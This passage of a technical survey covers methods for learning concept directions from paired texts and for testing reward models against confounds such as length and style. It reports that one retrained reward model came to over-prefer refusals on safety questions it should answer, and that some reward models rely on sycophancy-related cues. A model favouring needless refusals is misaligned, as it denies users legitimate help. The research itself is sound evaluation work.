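| "Correlated" concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Biographies (gender) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
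| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method's most impressive result is on the "correlated" concepts, but these are not confounded in the way natural edits are. The pairs consist of single words for occupations, such as "teacher" and "Lehrer", and each pair switches either between English and German or between English and French, never both. The set in which gender, language or both can change is a better test of confounding. The method is ahead there too, but only by three to five points, and the three kinds of change were equally common, which they would not be in a revision history.

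The sparse shift autoencoder's lead on correlated concepts also depends on the language model. With the much smaller Pythia 70M, the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.71 and a ready-made standard autoencoder scored 0.70. On sycophancy, the sparse shift autoencoder scored lower than the standard one, 0.43 to 0.49.

The labelled probe does far better on sycophancy and refusal, the most value-relevant concepts in the table. Someone who already has reliable labels should probably use them. But the probe's perfect score on sycophancy does not prove that it found sycophancy, because the answer letter in those pairs could reveal the label.

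The method has some advantages for steering. A direction for French learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects, while directions from standard sparse autoencoders did no better there than simple baselines. In the biography test, adding the gender direction to Gemma 2 2B made it write about female executives at a lower strength than was needed with the GemmaScope direction.

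It is unclear how well the recovery score predicts good steering. In a separate test, giving the autoencoder more dimensions than there were concepts lowered the score on the word pairs from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, but improved steering. The effect of extra dimensions matters for natural pairs because nobody knows how many concepts they contain.

Joshi and colleagues propose making pairs from ordinary text, even by drawing two texts at random. But they tested the method on constructed pairs, many of them single words, and used only small models except when comparing layers in Llama 3.1 8B. Pairs of unrelated texts fit the theory poorly. Real revisions fit it better because they leave most of a text unchanged, but there is very little evidence of how well the method works on them.

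### Taking an average direction apart

A related method, from *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, September 2026), tries to split a conventional average difference into parts. It uses two unpaired collections, such as answers to medical questions and answers to general ones. For each token in the first collection, it finds the token in the second with the most similar activation and subtracts that activation. This is meant to cancel what the two tokens have in common and leave the difference in context. In a revision pair, a word that the edit left unchanged could be matched to itself in the other version.

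They then train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 16 directions and uses about four of them for each difference. To name a direction, they add it to the model's activations, collect answers to ten general instructions, and have a language model compare these with the normal answers. They use other prompts to test whether the name fits. They also use language models to discard directions that are irrelevant, poorly described or duplicated, leaving between two and seven of the 16.

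For medical text, the surviving directions in one model concerned cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases. To measure consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 answers, then calculated how similar the names were. The table gives the range of average similarities across two models and two layers.

| Collection | Average difference | Separate directions |
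|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.14–0.21 | 0.33–0.46 |
| Unsafe answers | 0.16–0.50 | 0.29–0.55 |

The separate directions were more consistent in seven of the eight comparisons. In the exception, the average difference was mostly about cyberattacks, so its effects were already narrow. Part of the improvement comes from discarding bad directions, because applying the same filter to randomly chosen activation differences also helped. In most settings, however, the autoencoder's directions were more consistent than the filtered random ones.

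The directions still capture more than the intended concept. The one for research findings sometimes produced unusual capitalisation, or remarks about training neural networks on several processors. Hiramatsu and colleagues say they aim for directions with consistent, interpretable effects, and do not claim to recover the true underlying concepts.

They also found that the average direction for unsafe answers included a component associated with refusing requests, which works against the rest of the direction. A direction may therefore have a weak effect even when the model represents the concept well, because something else in the pairs partly cancels it.

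### Concepts as probabilities

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, published in January 2026, question what an activation represents in the first place. They treat concepts as discrete properties, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and prove that under certain conditions

activation ≈ A · (log-probabilities of the concepts, given the text) + b

where A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The conditions include that a text nearly determines its own concepts, and that changing the next word only slightly changes how probable the concepts are. On this account, the activation reflects how certain it is that a text has a property, and not how much of the property it has.

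The method that follows from this also uses an autoencoder, but trains it on whole activations from ordinary text, without pairs. Its values represent log-probabilities, so zero means that a concept is certainly present, whereas in a standard sparse autoencoder zero means that a feature is absent. Liu and colleagues therefore convert the values approximately back to probabilities before encouraging most of them to be small.

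Liu and colleagues used pairs only for testing. They trained a linear classifier on each of 27 existing sets of contrasts, each meant to isolate one concept. Their best version's features correlated with the classifiers' estimates at about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for standard sparse autoencoders. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters. When they used the features to classify texts in 113 datasets from a handful of examples, the results were often better than with standard sparse autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant.

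The correlations measure agreement with a classifier, so they can't reveal a confound that the classifier shares. Liu and colleagues note that even people find it hard to write two texts that differ in a single concept. Natural pairs would not solve this problem, but the rare pairs that change a single word for a stated reason could extend the tests beyond simple contrasts such as tense and gender.

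The three methods use pairs in different ways:

| | Sparse shift autoencoder | Steering vector dissection | Concept Component Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Joshi and colleagues | Hiramatsu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
| Trained on | Differences between paired texts | Differences between matched tokens from two collections | Activations of single texts |
| What someone must supply | Pairs that change varied combinations of concepts | Two collections that differ in the concept of interest | A large amount of ordinary text |
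| Theoretical basis | Proof of recovery from sparse changes | None claimed | Proof about activations, plus older theory of sparse recovery |
| Main weakness | Little testing on natural pairs | Language models choose and name the directions | Tested against classifiers on simple contrasts |

The sparse shift autoencoder has the most relevant theory for natural pairs. Concept Component Analysis relies partly on older sparse recovery results. Joshi and colleagues argue that such results usually require the concept directions to be nearly perpendicular, which seems unlikely for concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Their proof for the sparse shift autoencoder allows directions to overlap. Steering vector dissection has no comparable guarantee, but it is easier to apply when the texts are longer than a few words and the only goal is to learn what a direction contains.

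### Are concepts linear?

All of these methods assume that a concept has the same direction in every text. If making a legal letter more polite moves the activation one way and making a joke more polite moves it another, the average may not fit either. As described earlier, deleting one direction failed to remove sycophancy from reward models, which suggests that some value-relevant concepts do not have a single direction.

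If Liu and colleagues are right, activations are linear in log-probabilities. Even when a concept has a fixed direction, two edits that readers consider equally large could then shift activations by very different amounts, depending on how clear the text already was. The direction could still be useful, but the size of a shift would be a poor measure of how much an editor changed.

The success of steering shows that many concepts are linear enough for some purposes. It is weaker evidence for the stricter assumption in the proof by Joshi and colleagues, which covers every concept that varies in the pairs, not only the target concept. A concept that isn't linear could spread across several columns and contaminate the others.

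### What if honesty and harmlessness always move together?

The sparse shift autoencoder can in principle handle concepts whose directions overlap inside the model. This overlap is easy to confuse with a different problem, where concepts always change together in the pairs and no extraction method can separate them.

Honesty and harmlessness probably do not always change together in people's edits. Someone might remove flattery from feedback on a poem, which makes it more honest but not noticeably safer, or remove accurate but dangerous details from an answer, which improves only its safety. But a single source may contain few edits of either kind. A company's log of corrected customer service emails might contain neither, and the corrections would then yield a single direction for something like "acceptable to send".

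Such a direction could still work well for customer service emails. But if someone used it to make a model more honest where honesty is unwelcome, it might make the model more agreeable or evasive instead. Combining several sources could help, as could adding a modest number of synthetic pairs in which only one of the two concepts changes.

### Naming what was found

The method finds directions without labels, but it doesn't identify which concept each one represents. In the biography test, Joshi and colleagues had to use gender labels to pick out the gender direction, choosing the column that correlated best with them.

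Steered text can also have several explanations. At the highest strength, the gender direction made Gemma 2 2B continue a sentence about a chief executive who "walked into the boardroom and" with the words "herself in a glass cage". This continuation is ungrammatical, which suggests that the direction partly makes feminine pronouns more likely as the next word, rather than only making the executive a woman. Counting pronouns would not reveal this difference. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues admit that their probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking the opinion itself.

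Revision histories have an advantage here because editors explain some of their edits. One could extract directions without using these comments, then check which direction is most active in edits where the editor cites neutrality, clarity or a factual error. A false comment would do less harm in this check than in training, since it would only weaken a correlation. If the same direction were most active in edits for neutrality and edits for brevity, that would be a reason to look for more pairs before naming it.

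## Testing whether the right concept was learned

Held-out pairs from the same source can't reveal a confound they share with the training pairs. In the worked example's invented log of 1,000 corrected drafts, a model that judges only by length would pick the corrected text about 72% of the time on any held-out sample, and a larger sample would only make that estimate more precise.

Published benchmarks can contain the same confound. *UNMASK* found a length feature with an odds ratio of 2 even in a part of RewardBench 2 designed to be neutral. More informative tests, ordered roughly from least to most effort, use pairs in which the rival concept favors the wrong text, pairs from a source with different confounds, pairs that differ in only one concept, or interventions on the model.

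### Pairs in which the concepts disagree

In 80 pairs of the invented log, the more accurate text is the shorter one. A model that judges by accuracy picks the more accurate text in all 80, and one that prefers longer text picks it in none. A score of 50% on 80 pairs has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is small enough to tell these models apart. Only 12 pairs separate accuracy from hedging, and the margin on those is 28 points.

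These pairs are also the most valuable for training, but a model shouldn't be tested on pairs it trained on. One way to use them for both is to train five models, holding out a different fifth of the data from each, and test each model on the fifth it did not see.

*RM-Bench* (2024) contains such pairs by design. It gives each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A right answer can then be compared with a wrong one that is plainer, similar in style or more elaborate. When the benchmark came out, one of the best reward models scored 70.1% overall but 46.6% when the right answer was plainer than the wrong one.

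In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used RM-Bench to correct a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. They estimated how giving each training pair extra weight would change the model's loss on each kind of comparison. They then retrained the model with more weight on the pairs they estimated would lower the loss when style and correctness disagree and raise it when they agree. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after retraining.

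| Questions | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Right answer plainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| All | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

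The correction worked well for chat, where style now makes almost no difference and accuracy at equal style is intact. It had no effect on code. It went too far on safety questions that the model should answer, where accuracy at equal style fell by 17 points because the model more often preferred a refusal. The last column doesn't reflect this drop and instead shows a 14-point improvement. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected text was a short refusal.

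The gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same benchmark to set the weights and to measure the result. Accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0% on RewardBench 2, which they had also consulted when choosing settings.

### Regressing scores on many features

A test on disagreeing pairs covers one rival at a time. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined 17 unwanted features at once, including eloquence and positive sentiment, along with two wanted ones, helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each feature as present or absent in the texts of HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs. The researchers then fitted

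score = effect of the prompt + Σ β · (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0) + error

Each β is the estimated number of points a feature adds to the score when the other listed features stay the same. The equation was fitted to two versions of an open reward model, from before and after it was trained on HH-RLHF.

Training raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the one for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The model had therefore learned much of what its trainers wanted, but the coefficient for eloquence was still more than a third of the one for harmlessness. The model also scored the rejected text higher in 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on this dataset. In 8% of the pairs, it agreed with the human choice before training but not after.

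GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but in only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. These rates seem to exclude the 73% of pairs whose two texts got equivalent labels. Some of the human choices may have been careless, or the two models may share a mistaken idea of helpfulness. The regression can't distinguish these explanations because it treats the human choices as correct.

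Revel and colleagues also had a small model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the preferred text became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected text became more positive.

The regression is easy to run because it needs only labels and scores, but an unlisted feature can distort the coefficients, as in the worked example. The labels are also uncertain, since some changed when a different language model assigned them.

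### A source with different confounds

Testing on another source can expose a rival concept that nobody thought to list. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on three collections of helpfulness comparisons and tested each model on all three. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the original labels.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
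|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3. Part of that drop occurs because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict. Even a model trained on it reaches only 72.6%. It is fairer to compare models on the same test set. On Anthropic Helpful, the HelpSteer3 model is about 12 points behind the model trained on Anthropic Helpful. On UltraFeedback, it is only about 4 points behind the model trained on UltraFeedback.

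A poor result does not show which difference between the sources caused it. Le and colleagues point out that their sources differ in prompts, writing style, labelling method and standards all at once. For example, HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long as Anthropic Helpful's.

A good result can also mislead if the test collections share a confound. The preferred answer is longer in 56% to 59% of the pairs in all three collections, so a model that mildly favors longer answers would score better on every test. In three collections about harmlessness, the preferred answer is longer in only 34% to 43% of pairs, but those collections also have a different target. The ideal second source has the same target and the opposite confound. For the company with the corrected drafts, this might be a set of factual corrections that editors had to fit into a fixed space. Running the pre-training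 audit on the second source would show whether its confounds differ.

### Pairs that change one concept

Naturally occurring text pairs that differ in only one concept are rare, so researchers usually have to make them. Some tests, such as reWordBench, change only features that should not affect the score. Others change the target concept and check that the score changes too.

Artificial changes can be too easy to detect. *RewardBench 2* (2025) collected false answers that models gave naturally and others they gave when told to make subtle errors. Reward models were worse at spotting the natural errors. A high score on planted errors may therefore overstate how well a model will recognise real ones.

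Rewriting can also change more than the intended concept. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, reduce this problem by rewriting every text twice:

1. Take a text and note whether it has the attribute of interest, such as politeness.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to reverse the attribute again, starting from the first rewrite.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
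5. Average the differences over many texts.

The original text's score is not part of the calculation. If the language model corrects spelling whenever it rewrites, both rewrites have correct spelling, so the effect of spelling cancels.

In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews, but only to those beginning with a vowel. A reward model should not care about the first letter. One review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great" and had no typos, and it scored −5.6. The second began with "It" again, still without typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel costs 2 points:

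−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer:

−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The method gives the right average if the unintended changes follow the same pattern in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on whether the attribute is present. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for politeness, and the language model lengthens texts when making them polite and shortens them when making them blunt. If the extra length adds 0.3 points, the method will estimate the effect of politeness as 0.8 points. The method therefore removes side effects of rewriting in general, but not those specific to making a text more polite. Side effects of the second kind may be common when two concepts usually go together in human writing.

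Reber and colleagues also compared their method with a naive estimate, the difference in average score between texts with an attribute and texts without it. On several leading reward models, the naive estimates were much larger than theirs for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from naive measurement. The developers of one reward model had tried to remove several biases from an earlier model. Its length bias had fallen less than the naive estimate implied, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

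These results do not show that length bias is unimportant in general. The model in *Patterning in Practice* scored 67 points lower on mathematics when the wrong answer, rather than the right one, had the more elaborate style. Some of those comparisons pair an original text with a rewrite, so side effects of rewriting could contribute, but they are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The double rewrite is fairly cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 film reviews, but it works badly when the attribute doesn't apply to the text. When the language model was asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes more positive and then negative again, it produced "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". It is worth reading a sample of the rewrites before trusting the average.

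### A direction that carried an answer label

The most demanding tests change the model's behaviour and look for side effects. For a reward model, this means using it to train a language model or select its answers, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. For a concept direction, it means steering the model along that direction, including on questions the model already answers correctly.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, August 2026) ran this test on a direction that seemed to repair a fault in logical judgement. Llama 3.2 1B had to say whether one statement followed from another ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). It answered "entailment" almost every time, even when asked whether "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob".

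The researchers computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activation on contradictions it had missed from its average on contradictions it had recognised. Adding this direction on contradiction questions raised accuracy to 100%. But the model had answered "contradiction" for every recognised contradiction and "entailment" for every missed one, so the direction could have encoded a preference for the word "contradiction".

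Yuan and Vlachos then steered the model on 500 questions whose correct answer was "entailment". Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false answers of "contradiction". The direction had not improved the model's logic. They ran several further controls:

- **Bias on the label:** Adding a constant to the output score of the answer word gave the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning tests.
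- **Position:** Steering only at the answer word produced the whole improvement, while steering only during the written reasoning produced none.
- **Another model:** A linear map carried the direction over to a Qwen model, where it raised accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. A random map did not help.
- **Early layer:** Steering at layer 2 instead of layer 13 helped much less and turned 3,465 correct answers into wrong ones.
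- **Shuffled groups:** A direction computed after shuffling the successes and failures still made the model answer "contradiction", while random directions had no effect.

The position control is especially convincing, because a repair to the model's reasoning should have some effect while the model reasons. The shuffled control is harder to interpret, because randomly formed groups should differ very little and the paper gives two incompatible descriptions of which questions they contained. The paper also says that no steering strength avoids the damage, but its table lists three weaker strengths with perfect accuracy. Those figures may cover only contradictions, so it is unclear how much harm weaker steering would do.

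Natural pairs could produce the same fault. If users who correct medical answers usually add a line recommending a doctor, a direction for caution learned from their corrections may mostly make that line more likely. Steering the model on questions it already answers cautiously, and on questions where a doctor is irrelevant, would help reveal this.

### Measuring side effects more widely

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers one behaviour at several strengths and records how fast each of 67 behaviours changes. Each behaviour must be tested on prompts where it could appear. Arithmetic questions, for example, give a model few chances to flatter the user. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also recommends using several strengths, and measuring both general ability and the behaviours that should stay the same.

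Asking the model for the behaviour in the prompt is a useful baseline for steering. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the topic, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting. Newer steering methods do better, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven kinds of side effect and found that no steering method clearly beat prompting when all of these were included.

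The same paper found that weak steering sometimes improved behaviours it was not meant to affect. Reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains, which suggests that the direction itself contained other concepts. If any small disturbance could produce the gains, steering in the opposite direction should have produced them too.

Comparing extraction methods can also be informative. *SteeringSafety* (2025) used two methods to extract a direction for one kind of hallucination. The direction from principal components reduced another kind of hallucination, while the direction from average differences made it worse.

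### Symptoms and likely faults

None of these symptoms is proof of a particular fault, but each suggests what to check next.

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Good accuracy on held-out pairs, collapse on disagreeing pairs | The model relies on the rival concept | Accuracy when the rival is equal in both texts |
| A correction helps on disagreeing pairs but hurts when the rival is equal | Overcorrection | Good texts that need the penalised feature, such as full answers to safe questions |
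| Good accuracy on one source, poor accuracy on another | A confound, or different standards in the two sources | A model trained on the second source, and an audit of both |
| Good accuracy on planted errors, poor accuracy on natural ones | The model detects signs of artificial editing | Errors that people or models made unprompted |
| A large effect in raw averages that vanishes after two rewrites | A correlation in the test texts, not a bias in the model | The same estimate on a differently balanced sample |
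| A direction changes topic as well as tone | Unequal topics on the two sides, or excessive strength | Weaker steering, then a direction from pairs with matched topics |
| A direction fixes failures but spoils correct answers | A preference for one answer or phrase | Steering only at the answer, and a direct bias towards that answer |
| Opposite signs of a direction have opposite side effects | Other concepts mixed into the direction | Which of them also changes within the pairs |

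### Whether the people were right

Suppose a forum's voters prefer definite answers to qualified ones, as the Reddit votes in *SHP-2* suggest. A reward model that learns this preference will accurately predict held-out votes and votes from a similar forum. If someone removes the qualifications from an answer and changes nothing else, its score will rise, as the voters would want. These results would correctly show that the model had learned the voters' preference, but it could still be a poor guide to what a cautious doctor should write.

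The tests can reveal such a problem only if someone has decided that the target is accuracy rather than popularity. That decision has to come from outside the pairs. Fact-checkers can then compare the voters' choices on factual claims with the evidence. They can't do this for the Kialo pair that changed "African American soldiers" to "Black soldiers", because the edit doesn't turn on a fact. A reward model may predict that edit perfectly, but people have to judge whether it was an improvement, and they may reasonably disagree.
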